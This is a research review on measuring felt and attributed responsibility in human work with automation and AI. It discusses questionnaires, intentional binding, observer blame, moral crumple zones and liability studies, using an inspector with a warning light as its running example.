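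People who only imagine being at fault also don't risk losing their jobs. In their first study, Nyilasy and colleagues checked whether a wish to look good affected the answers, using four statements such as "I always tell the truth, no matter what". Scores on these statements were not significantly related to how much responsibility participants accepted. This is reassuring for an anonymous online study, but less so for a factory where a manager might read the answers.

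Hackman and Oldham's work shows how to reduce this problem in a real workplace. Researchers collected the questionnaires on site and promised that nobody in the organisation would see an individual's answers. Employees could withhold their names, and about 10% did. Confidentiality matters even more for questions about responsibility, since an inspector may reasonably fear that an answer such as "I don't feel responsible for the parts I accept" will be brought up in a disciplinary hearing.

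Interviews can also reveal kinds of responsibility that a rating would miss. For their thesis *Who's in charge?*, Erhardsson and Lidander (2020) interviewed frequent users of a car with partial driving automation. They distinguish a responsibility to keep people safe from a responsibility to watch for situations the driver trusts the car less to handle. Two drivers could both rate their responsibility at 6 out of 7 even if one watched the road constantly and the other only at junctions.

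### The lack of a standard scale

No questionnaire on felt responsibility in work with automation or AI appears to have become standard, and researchers were still writing or adapting their own items in 2026. Faas et al. and Nyilasy et al. both adapted responsibility items from a 2004 study of human-robot work by Hinds, Roberts and Jones. One used a statement rated on a seven-point scale, and the other used a slider between two parties. Any evidence for the original items may not apply to either version. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of attitudes to AI in facial surgery, includes six responsibility items in a questionnaire written for that study.

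*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) develops and validates two scales on related subjects, one measuring how cooperative people find an AI and the other how far they see their work with it as teamwork. These scales cannot replace questions about responsibility, because a user who finds a machine very cooperative could feel either more or less responsible as a result.

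### A specimen questionnaire

The questionnaire below is this reference's own proposal and has not been validated. It is written for the factory inspector and has separate items for contribution, duty, felt answerability and expected blame. He answers the overall question from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) and the others from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Part | Item | Scoring |
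|---|---|---|
| Overall | How responsible do you feel for your last 50 decisions to accept or reject a part? | As given |
| Contribution | What I saw when I looked at the part usually settled my choice. | As given |
| | I mostly went by the colour of the light. | Reversed |
| Duty | My job includes catching defective parts that get a green light. | As given |
| | My job is only to do what the light indicates. | Reversed |
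| Felt answerability | I feel that I should be able to justify each of my choices. | As given |
| | When the light is wrong, I don't feel that I owe anyone an explanation. | Reversed |
| Expected blame | My supervisor would blame me if I accepted a defective part under a green light. | Separate |
| | My supervisor would blame me if I rejected a good part under a green light. | Separate |

The overall question comes first so that the other items do not influence it. The analyst reverses an answer by subtracting it from 8. The analyst can then average the two answers for each part (contribution, duty and answerability), but should never add the parts together.

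The two answers on blame should stay separate because they are about opposite mistakes, and the difference between the answers may help explain why an inspector follows or overrules the light.

The contribution items avoid the problem with Q3 to Q5. Someone who pressed buttons at random should disagree with both items, since neither the part nor the light determined his choices. After one item is reverse-scored, his answers would be 1 and 7, and the analyst could see that they conflict. Their average of 4 would not show this, so the analyst should also report how many people gave conflicting answers.

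The duty items measure what the inspector believes his job is, and the analyst can compare this with the written record of his assignment. A low score from an inspector whose contract makes him answerable for every part suggests that he has misunderstood the contract or that his supervisor has told him something different. To learn how responsible he thinks others are, the analyst can repeat the overall question for the machine, its supplier and the supervisor, and explain that the answers need not add up to a fixed total.

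Before using the questionnaire, the analyst should interview a few inspectors about what they think each item means. A larger group should then answer the questionnaire twice, about a week apart and with the same machine, to show how stable the scores are.

Two experiments would test whether the parts measure different things. In one, inspectors use a poor machine and then a good one under the same instructions. Their contribution scores should fall, in line with the log, while their duty scores should stay about the same. In the other, the supervisor tells a randomly chosen half of the inspectors that she will review their decisions. Those inspectors should expect more blame than the rest, but their contribution scores should change only if the log shows that they used the light differently. If scores on all four parts rise and fall together in both experiments, the inspectors are probably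 reporting one general impression, and the analyst should not present the results as four separate measurements.

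## Using the sense of agency as an indirect measure

People can easily change their answers to a questionnaire about responsibility, as an inspector might if he fears that his manager will read it. Some researchers therefore look for a sign of felt responsibility that is harder to adjust. Many of them use the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They ask people either to rate how much control they felt or to estimate the time between an action and its effect.

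The question about time relies on *intentional binding*, also called temporal binding. People tend to judge the same interval between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Ratings of control can be distorted in the same ways as ratings of responsibility, but few people would guess that an estimate in milliseconds has anything to do with either. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, prefer binding to direct questions for this reason. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, left out ratings of control, partly because people who have just said they felt in control might then judge the machine more favourably.

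This approach assumes that the sense of agency and the sense of responsibility rise and fall together. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) states that giving an order lowers the giver's sense of agency and so "inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility". Few experiments have measured both in the same people.

### One trial and its score

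Salatino and colleagues had 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play the part of drone operators. Each trial went as follows:

1. A grid shows the positions of allied soldiers and, in two trials out of three, an enemy.
2. The cadet presses one key to attack or another to hold fire, and presses again to confirm.
3. After 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds (ms), a tone sounds.
4. The cadet marks on a scale from 0 to 1,000 ms how long the tone took to follow the confirmation.

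The score compares the estimate with the real interval, but laboratories calculate it differently. If the tone came after 500 ms and the cadet's estimate was 380 ms, the score could be any of these:

| Calculation | Score | Stronger binding gives |
|---|---|---|
| Real minus estimated | 120 ms | A higher score |
| Estimated minus real | −120 ms | A more negative score |
| Estimated divided by real | 0.76 | A lower score |
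| Estimate alone | 380 ms | A lower score |

A score on its own means little, because people are poor at judging short intervals. In the experiment in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people's estimates averaged 740 ms for a real interval of 600 ms, 770 ms for 800 ms and 820 ms for 1,000 ms. Dividing estimated by real time gives 1.23 for the shortest interval and 0.82 for the longest. The same people therefore seem to show no binding after a short delay and strong binding after a long one.

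Researchers can deal with this by using each delay equally often in every condition and adding a baseline in which the effect occurs without any action by the participant. The cadets' experiment had no such baseline. The cadets underestimated the interval by 119 to 147 ms on average, depending on the type of trial, but we can't tell how much of that was binding and how much was a general tendency to guess low, so only the differences between conditions are informative. Some people can't do the task. Vantrepotte and colleagues excluded 6 of their 40 participants for giving estimates that barely followed the real intervals.

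### How automation changes the sense of agency

The best-known experiment on automation is reported in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012). Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them experts at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane. When another aircraft appeared on its path, a new heading had to be chosen, set with a scroll wheel and engaged with a button. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level the machine chose the heading, at the third it also set it, and at the highest it also engaged it. A message 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the heading was engaged reported whether the manoeuvre had worked.

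Participants estimated that delay after every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Their estimates grew longer and their ratings fell with each increase in automation. The estimates changed clearly at the two longer delays but not at 0.75 seconds.

Berberian and colleagues also correlated the two measures within each person and found an average correlation of −0.84, which they take as support for binding as a measure of agency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation uses only four points, one per level of automation, and any two quantities that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly. The number of steps the machine performed would probably correlate with the other measure about as strongly as the time estimates do.

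At the highest level, it is also hard to separate the effect of losing control from that of losing the keypress, because participants pressed nothing and instead timed the gap between a light and the message. The three lower levels make a fairer comparison, since everyone pressed the same button and timed the same interval. Estimates still lengthened across those levels, which suggests that binding depends on choosing and preparing an action as well as on carrying it out.

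Automation can also increase the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people in two experiments to use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Participants were not told that the computer removed a fixed percentage of their error. After each trial, they rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

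Participants felt more in control when the computer removed 33% of the error than when it gave no help. Their ratings of control did not differ significantly from the unaided level at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and fell below it only at 95% and 100%. Their ratings of performance stayed well above the unaided level throughout. Ueda and colleagues write that the sense of agency begins to decline beyond 90% automation, but the decline seems to have started earlier, and 90% is the level beyond which ratings fell below those for unaided control.

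"Level of automation" means different things in the two experiments. Berberian and colleagues visibly automated steps of the participant's task, while Ueda and colleagues secretly improved movements that participants still made themselves, so participants could credit themselves with the good results. Even when the machine cut their errors by nine tenths, they did not report significantly less control than they did without help, which matters for anyone using such ratings to measure responsibility.

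People can even report control over something they did not affect. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had 24 people press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. Participants knew that a system would often stop the circle regardless of what they did, and it did so in 86% of trials. They rated their agency at about 6 out of 10 in those trials, compared with just under 7 when their keypress stopped the circle. If the circle flashed when they pressed the key, the rating rose from 5.8 to 6.1, although the flash had nothing to do with braking. Participants couldn't be sure which trials were automatic, so the middling ratings may partly reflect doubt about who had stopped the circle. Still, a designer could use such a flash to make an inspector feel more in control without giving him more influence.

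Vantrepotte and colleagues found a pattern in binding that conflicts with the flight simulator results. Their participants had to avoid a moving cloud of dots by pressing a left or right arrow key, and a sound followed each press. They chose the key themselves in some trials and had to press the system's choice in others. The system's accuracy was below, close to or above that of the participants. It displayed its confidence in half of the trials.

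The 34 people in the analysis underestimated the interval by 159 ms with the least reliable system, 146 ms with the middle one and 127 ms with the most reliable. Binding was slightly stronger when the system picked the key (151 ms) than when the participant did (137 ms), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clear in trials without a confidence display (156 ms against 121 ms). In the flight simulator, by contrast, binding weakened when people could no longer choose the heading.

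Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more mental effort into a task when they can't rely on the machine, and that binding reflects this effort. They did not measure effort directly. If they are right, a strong binding score may mean that someone is working hard, not that they are in control.

The forced trials also show why binding cannot replace a measured share of responsibility. When the system picks the key and the person has to press it, the ResQu share is 0%, because the machine's choice fully determines the person's. Yet binding was at least as strong in those trials as in the ones where people chose for themselves.

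### Agency and responsibility in the same people

The drone experiment can directly test whether binding can be used to measure felt responsibility. The cadets completed three blocks of trials. In one they had only a basic display, in another the system also showed the risk to allied soldiers, and in the third it recommended whether to attack. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

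Average ratings of felt responsibility were 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk information and 59 with the recommendation. Binding, calculated from the time estimates, did not change significantly (p = 0.495). The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect on binding, but the time estimates alone would not have revealed the 25-point fall in felt responsibility.

The tone may explain part of this. It followed the keypress in the same way in every block, regardless of whether anyone died, while the rating concerned the decision to attack. But the tone can't explain all of it, because help with choosing a heading did weaken binding in the flight simulator.

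Comparing the types of trial raises another problem. Binding was weaker when an attack might kill allies (119 ms) than when there was no such dilemma (about 146 ms), the opposite of what Salatino and colleagues had predicted. If binding measured felt responsibility, the cadets felt less responsible when allies' lives were at risk. The responsibility ratings can't be used to check this, because each rating covered a whole block of trials.

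*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which 36 cadets and officers made decisions with and without recommendations from an AI system. They rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome of each decision. The average rating was 69 with AI and 75 without. It was also slightly lower when they had 4 seconds to decide (71) than when they had 15 (73). Both differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale.

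The 2025 experiment did not measure agency, so it cannot show whether a loss of agency caused the drop. Its introduction cites the flight simulator study as evidence that automation lowers the sense of responsibility, but in that study Berberian and colleagues measured time estimates and ratings of causation and did not ask about responsibility. Anyone reviewing this literature should check which of these a cited study measured.

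Le and colleagues measured both control and binding in two experiments, with 123 and 102 people included in the analyses. Participants pressed a key to stop a growing circle before it turned red and cost them points. In some blocks, a program called Bobby could also stop it. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour shortly afterwards. Participants then held down a key for as long as they thought the interval between the tone and the colour change had lasted, and rated their control from 1 to 100.

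| Condition | Control rating | Estimated ÷ real interval |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Only watching the circle | 32 | 1.10 |
| Acting alone | 69 | 0.98 |
| Bobby could also act | 63 | 0.91 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Acting alone | 72 | 0.89 |
| Acting alone while Bobby watched | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby could also act | 62 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people felt less control but showed stronger binding. The evidence for the drop in control is very strong. The evidence for stronger binding is modest. Over both experiments, the data are about three times as likely if Bobby made a difference to binding as if he did not. Le and colleagues interpret ratings of control as a conscious attribution of responsibility, but they did not ask about responsibility either. Anyone inferring responsibility from their results would reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

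People may also accept responsibility for things they feel little control over. A shift supervisor may answer for the inspectors' mistakes without pressing any of the buttons herself. *Only giving orders?* describes an experiment by Pfister and colleagues in which one person's action led another person to act, and neither showed binding with the final outcome. The supervisor might likewise show no binding with the acceptance of a bad part and still sincerely say that it was her responsibility.

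Even the cadets who received recommendations gave ratings well above the midpoint of the scale. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets showed a weaker implicit sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, and suggests that the cadets did not take full authorship of the decision. But a cadet who disobeys an order may expect to answer for it more than for anything else he does, and a time estimate can't show whether he accepts that responsibility.

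Some evidence links the sense of agency to moral judgement. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, people with stronger binding and higher agency ratings judged accidental harm more severely. However, they were judging other people's actions, so the result does not show how responsible they felt for their own.

### The dispute over what binding measures

Critics argue that binding reflects a belief about cause and effect and has little to do with agency. They think people judge any two events to be closer together in time if they believe one caused the other. Le and colleagues cite Buehner (2012) and Kirsch and colleagues (2019), who found binding in chains of events without any intentional action. They also cite Suzuki and colleagues (2019), who found similar binding after voluntary and involuntary movements, although Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) report the contrary.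 *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a 2019 review, comes close to the critics' view when it describes the flight simulator result as a weaker perception of the causal link between an action and its effect.

Expecting the tone could also shorten the estimates. An inspector who presses Reject knows when to start listening for the tone, while someone watching a machine press the button may be caught by surprise. An experiment that compares the two would not separate the effect of being in control from the effect of being ready for the tone.

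Defenders of binding, including Scott and colleagues (2022), reply that it is still a valid sign of agency in voluntary action if the experiment controls for causality. For the inspector, this would mean comparing trials in which he presses Reject with trials in which a motor pushes his finger onto the button after a countdown, with the tone following at the same delays in both. The button would cause the tone either way and he would know when to expect it, so shorter estimates for his own presses would be better evidence of agency. The experiments on automation described here don't make this comparison. In Le and colleagues' baseline, participants watched the circle stop by itself and pressed nothing.

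Several earlier studies also found poor agreement between binding and ratings. Researchers commonly explain it with a distinction from Synofzik and colleagues (2008) between a basic feeling of having caused something and a considered judgement of having been in control. The judgement also draws on what people know about the situation, such as whether a partner could have acted. If binding reflects the feeling and ratings reflect the judgement, both measures can be right even when they disagree. But if so, binding is a worse substitute for asking people how responsible they are, because people answering that question also consider their duties, the alternatives they had and who else was involved.

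### When the measure is useful

A rating of control is a reasonable measure of felt control and takes only a few seconds to collect. Researchers can ask for it alongside questions about responsibility to see whether someone who accepts little responsibility also felt unable to influence the result. The rating cannot establish that the person was actually unable to influence it, since people rated their control at about 6 out of 10 for the automatic braking.

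Binding can help with a narrower task, comparing two versions of a machine when the same people use both. For example, it could help show whether an extra automatic step after the inspector presses Reject weakens the connection he perceives between his press and what follows. The effect has to come within a second or two of the action, so binding can't be used for delayed outcomes such as a customer receiving a bad part a month later.

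The sense of agency is not a suitable measure for comparing one inspector with another. In the experiments with Bobby, the ratio of estimated to real time had a standard deviation of about 0.4 between people, while Bobby's ability to act changed the average by only 0.05 to 0.07. The method also needs a tone and a time estimate after each of many decisions, so it can be used in a simulator but not on a production line that allows two seconds per part. Analysts still have to ask inspectors how responsible they feel.

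## Asking other people how responsible the user was

A manager, customer or juror who judges the inspector usually knows less than he does about what he saw and why he made his choice. Researchers ask these people to rate how responsible someone was, sometimes after watching the person work but more often after reading about an accident. A rating that looks too high is hard to interpret, because the rater may have overestimated the inspector's influence on the result, or may have understood his influence but rated how well he did his duty instead.

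### Watching someone else use the machine

Each of the 30 inspectors in Douer and Meyer's 2022 experiment had an observer, another student who sat behind the inspector and saw the rectangle, the light, the choice and the score for all 200 items. After each machine, both filled in the same questionnaire in separate parts of the laboratory. Douer and Meyer again measured responsibility by averaging three statements about use of the machine, now worded to apply to "the human". The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

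| | Poor machine | Good machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors rating themselves | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Observers rating the inspectors | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Both the inspectors and the observers thought the inspectors contributed less when the machine was good, but the observers saw a smaller difference. The paper's text calls the effect of role highly significant, but its analysis shows no overall difference between the two groups' ratings, only a difference in how they responded to the two machines. At the end, everyone rated which machine the inspector had relied on more, on a seven-point scale with "no difference" in the middle. The average answer favoured the good machine in both groups, at 6.2 for the inspectors and 5.0 for the observers.

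Douer and Meyer link these results to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character or ability and overlook their circumstances. They had predicted that observers would assign inspectors too much responsibility, especially with the poor machine, which led to many mistakes. The responsibility ratings do not support this prediction, since with the poor machine the observers' average rating was slightly lower than the inspectors' own.

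Their evidence for a bias comes mainly from ratings of ability. The poor machine and the inspectors were equally good at telling items apart, but the inspectors rated the machine at about 3.7 and themselves at 4.3. Observers who saw the poor machine first rated it 5.0, while those who had already seen the good one rated it only 3.6. The inspectors seem to have blamed the machine for shared failures, and the observers' opinion of it depended heavily on whether they had seen the good machine first.

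Another, simpler explanation for the observers' responsibility ratings is uncertainty. When an inspector rejects an item after seeing a red light, an observer can't tell whether the inspector followed the light or would have rejected the item anyway. People who are unsure tend to answer near the middle of a scale, and both of the observers' averages are closer to the middle than the inspectors' are. An analyst could test this by having inspectors record a provisional choice before the light comes on, so that observers can see whether the light changes it.

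These observers watched every decision and learned every result. A manager who hears only about the part that a customer returned has much less information, and Douer and Meyer suspect that such observers make larger errors.

### A ruined container of milk

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) compared a calculated share of responsibility with the opinions of real colleagues. They studied a cheese factory in Israel where an operator and a shift supervisor run the control room. Each of 30 milk containers has a sensor that signals when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor signal that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later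 a green product comes out on the production line.

To calculate the operator's share, Douer and colleagues first worked out how often an alert is correct. A container's milk lasts four hours on average and cleaning takes one, so each container produces 24 / 5 = 4.8 correct alerts a day. One false alert a month, spread over 30 containers and 27 working days, comes to 1 / (30 × 27), or 0.0012 per container per day. The probability that an alert is correct is therefore 4.8 / 4.8012, or 99.975%.

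The operator has some independent knowledge, because he may remember when he last filled a container. Operators estimated that they could judge correctly 90% of the time whether a container was empty. If the operator thinks that a container still holds milk when an alert arrives, the chance that it is empty is

(0.99975 × 0.1) / (0.99975 × 0.1 + 0.00025 × 0.9) = 99.78%

Flushing a container that holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is about 0.0022 × 5,040 = 11 shekels for obeying it and 0.9978 × 750 = 748 shekels for checking. He should therefore obey the alert even when he thinks it is false. Because the alert determines what an ideal operator does, his share of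 the responsibility is zero under the ResQu model.

Douer and colleagues call this figure his objective responsibility. It is a theoretical share because they had no log of what the operators did.

Five employees then read three short scenarios and rated the operator's responsibility for the loss from 0 to 100%:

| Scenario | Operator | Supervisor and finance chief | Quality manager | Production worker |
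|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator obeys a false alert on a busy morning and ruins milk worth 10,000 shekels. The supervisor, who is away, had filled the container half an hour earlier. | Low | Full | Full | Full |
| A tired operator obeys a false alert and ruins milk worth 2,000 shekels. He remembers that the container was full some hours ago. | Low | Partial | Partial | Full |
| The operator doubts an alert and checks. The alert was right, and the delay costs 750 shekels. | Low | Still responsible | Low | Still responsible |

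Douer and colleagues see something like the fundamental attribution error here. In the two scenarios where the milk was ruined, the operator made the best choice according to the calculation, but nearly everyone else held him responsible. They warn that managers may punish operators for rightly trusting a reliable machine.

The employees may instead have understood how reliable the alert was and judged that the operator had neglected a duty to ask. Their explanations support this reading. The supervisor said that the operator could have called him before flushing the container. The milk normally lasts four hours, so whoever had filled the container half an hour earlier would have known that it was almost certainly not empty. The finance chief and the quality manager also criticised the operator for not consulting the supervisor.

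The calculation leaves out this duty. It averages over all alerts, including those that arrive when a container is due to run out, and it allows only two actions, pressing the button and climbing the ladder. By this reference's calculation, a check is worthwhile once the chance that the container has milk in it exceeds 13%. The supervisor's memory could raise the chance above that level, though the operator's never could.

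It is less clear that the duty was reasonable. The dairy gets about 144 alerts a day and only one false alert for every 3,900 correct ones, so each call before a flush would save about 1.30 shekels on average, probably less than the call would cost in working time. Calling makes sense only if something about the alert looks odd, and nothing in the scenario suggests that the operator knew when the supervisor had filled the container. If the control-room screen had shown the time since each filling, the operator would not have needed to call. On these figures, the design of the screen deserves at least as much scrutiny as the operator.

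The scenario with the needless check also suggests that the employees were applying a rule about care. Most said the operator had acted correctly, although the calculation counts his check as a mistake. The quality manager explained she always prefers a check when there is any doubt, even at a small cost.

The study doesn't show which reading is right. It had one person in each role, and some of them had a stake in the answer. The supervisor in the scenario had filled the container and then left the room, production workers have to clean up after such mistakes, and the operator was judging his own job. The two scenarios with ruined milk also differ in the size of the loss and how plausible the alert was, so either difference could explain why three people became more lenient. Douer and colleagues describe the answers as anecdotal.

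### Drivers who fail to take over

In a much larger study, a survey of almost 5,000 people described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, respondents also blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both had made mistakes.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for a driver who is in a poor position to take over. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about one crash, in which a car had driven itself for a long time without trouble, then met a situation it couldn't handle and told its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to. Depending on the version, Robyn had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news on the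 car's screen, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants rated the driver Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to take control from 0 to 100. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower.

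Participants recognised that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated an attentive driver's ability at about 75 and a distracted driver's at about 41, as estimated in this reference from the published coefficients. But their ratings of ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver, and they blamed distracted drivers more than attentive ones. It made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to look away or had drifted off. Participants did not blame the car or the manufacturer more when the driver was less able to act.

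Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. Because anyone who supervises an automated car for a long time becomes less alert, they think some of the blame should move to the automation or its manufacturer. Most participants instead wrote that the driver had chosen to use such a car, should have known from the manual what it required, and ought to have been supervising it. On this view, distraction is the driver's fault, so it does not excuse the driver. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible.

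Distraction both reduces a driver's ability and breaks a rule, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge a driver who was unable to act through no fault of their own. The attentive Robyn comes closest to such a driver, and participants still blamed Robyn far more than the car. But they read only that Robyn failed to take control, and may have assumed that a better driver would have succeeded.

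An ability rating of 41 also means participants thought a distracted driver had some chance of avoiding the crash. The paper bases its claim that drivers cannot reasonably avoid such crashes on driver behavior research that participants had not read. Most also had little experience with partly automated cars, since 201 of the 250 people recruited never or rarely drove one.

### The moral crumple zone

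*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this kind of blame its best-known name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to a failed automated system protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having had only limited control.

One of her main examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this model. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the stall became extreme, and started again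 whenever a pilot made the right correction.

Elish traces the blame partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands control to the pilots with the required notice, and no certificate covers how well the pilots and autopilot work together after that. By this standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so only the pilots could be blamed.

She does not claim that operators in these accidents did nothing wrong, or that people always blame them. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the story became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. They are also more likely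 if the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who has to catch a medical chatbot's bad advice and is blamed for missing it.

The concept comes from accident histories and news coverage, which cannot show how common such misplaced blame is. To show that a particular operator is in a moral crumple zone, researchers need evidence that the operator had little control, that people blamed the operator heavily, and that the blame was excessive. The dairy study provides evidence of the first two, though from only five raters. The third is in doubt because there may have been a duty to consult.

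### Blaming whoever broke the rule

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no preference for blaming humans when a human and a machine had both contributed to some harm. Across three studies, 628 participants read about humans and machines that acted independently of one another on the road, in medicine or in war. They blamed those that had violated a norm more than those that had not, and this difference was much the same for humans and machines. In the final study, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less.

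These results are compatible with those of Beckers and colleagues. The human and the machine in Meier and colleagues' stories each had their own job, whereas the driver of a partly automated car also has to supervise the machine. Any mistake the car makes can therefore also look like the driver's failure to supervise it. If so, drivers attract blame because they have accepted a duty to supervise, and a moral crumple zone forms when someone gives an operator a duty that nobody could carry out.

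Being human may still make some difference. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants rate the blame that a user and an AI system deserved, from 0 to 100, after money disappeared from hacked bank accounts. They then exchanged the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out:

| Instruction | Blame for an AI that did the hacking | Blame for a human who did the hacking |
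|---|---|---|
| "Make money", with no method given | 74 | 94 |
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |

People blamed an AI much less for hacking if it had been explicitly told to, but the same instruction hardly reduced the blame on a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free to refuse. An inspector who says "the machine told me to" may therefore get little sympathy, although a green light from a machine is much less suspicious than an order to hack.

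In another of their studies, the stories also included a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Participants then held the user less responsible but judged the AI much as before. A survey that asks only about the user and the machine may overstate the user's share of the blame, because raters have no other human to consider.

People seem to blame a person less when the job gives that person less to do. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults about a flawed legal recommendation. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.4 when it had drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and 3.9 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. But the AI's work, the reviewer's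 authority and the opportunities to step in all changed together, so Liu and Li cannot tell which of these mattered.

A 2026 conference paper, *In the loop, out of sync*, separates some of these factors. Participants read about a hospital's AI system that gave a patient too low a priority, and the patient died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve every decision the system made or only stepped in when necessary. Their ratings dropped sharply only when the nurse had no control once the system was running.

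A second experiment added versions in which the system did not respond to the considerations people thought decisive and nobody properly understood its limits. Participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible in these versions, but did not hold the nurse less responsible. The two experiments had 780 participants in total.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in an earlier survey of 3,315 Americans, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Respondents judged the supervisor of an AI more responsible if the AI worked under supervision than if it was completely autonomous.

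These studies suggest that people hold someone less responsible when the person's role is narrower, but hardly less when the role stays the same and the person is unable to carry it out. The comparison is across different stories and samples, and none of the studies varied both factors independently. If the pattern holds for the inspector, people would blame him less if he lost the power to overrule the light, but almost as much as before if the line sped up until he had no time to look.

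### Asking about reasonableness

Following a machine's advice sometimes protects a person from criticism. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented a malpractice case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In the case, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

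When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted it an average score of 5.5 and doctors who rejected it 4.7. The gap was about 0.7 when German doctors did the rating and about 0.5 when other Germans did. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it scored about the same. Rejecting the standard dose also means departing from normal care, so the gap does not come only from raters favoring doctors who follow the AI.

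The dairy's staff were much harder on an operator who followed the machine, but they had answered a different question. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to take it as settled that the treatment had caused the harm, and asked only about the quality of the decision. Douer and colleagues asked how responsible the operator was "for the losses". Someone could quite consistently think that an operator acted as any careful person would and that he still has to answer for the milk. (The supervisor did not take this view. In a separate rating, he said that the operator had acted wrongly.)

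### Questions that reveal the reason for a rating

An analyst who wants to know whether managers overrate the inspector's influence should ask them about it directly. The questions below are this reference's own suggestion and have not been tested. Each of the first four has an answer that the analyst can check:

| Question for the manager | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| Of 100 parts with a green light, how many are defective? | The machine's error rate |
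| Of 100 defective parts with a green light, how many could this inspector catch? | His log, or the calculation for an ideal user |
| What should he have done differently? | The written procedure |
| Would a careful inspector have accepted this part? | The evidence he had at the time |
| How much blame do he, his employer and the machine's supplier each deserve, from 0 to 100? | Nothing, since this is an opinion |

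An ideal inspector with poor eyesight and the good machine catches only about 7 of every 100 defective parts that get a green light. A manager who thinks the inspector could catch 80 has misjudged his influence, and showing her the real figure may change her mind. If another manager answers 7 and still blames him fully, she is judging him by a duty she thinks he has, so she and the analyst disagree about what his job requires.

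As with users' ratings of themselves, the analyst should withhold the outcome from a randomly chosen half of the raters, because everyone in the dairy, car-crash and malpractice studies knew that something had gone wrong.

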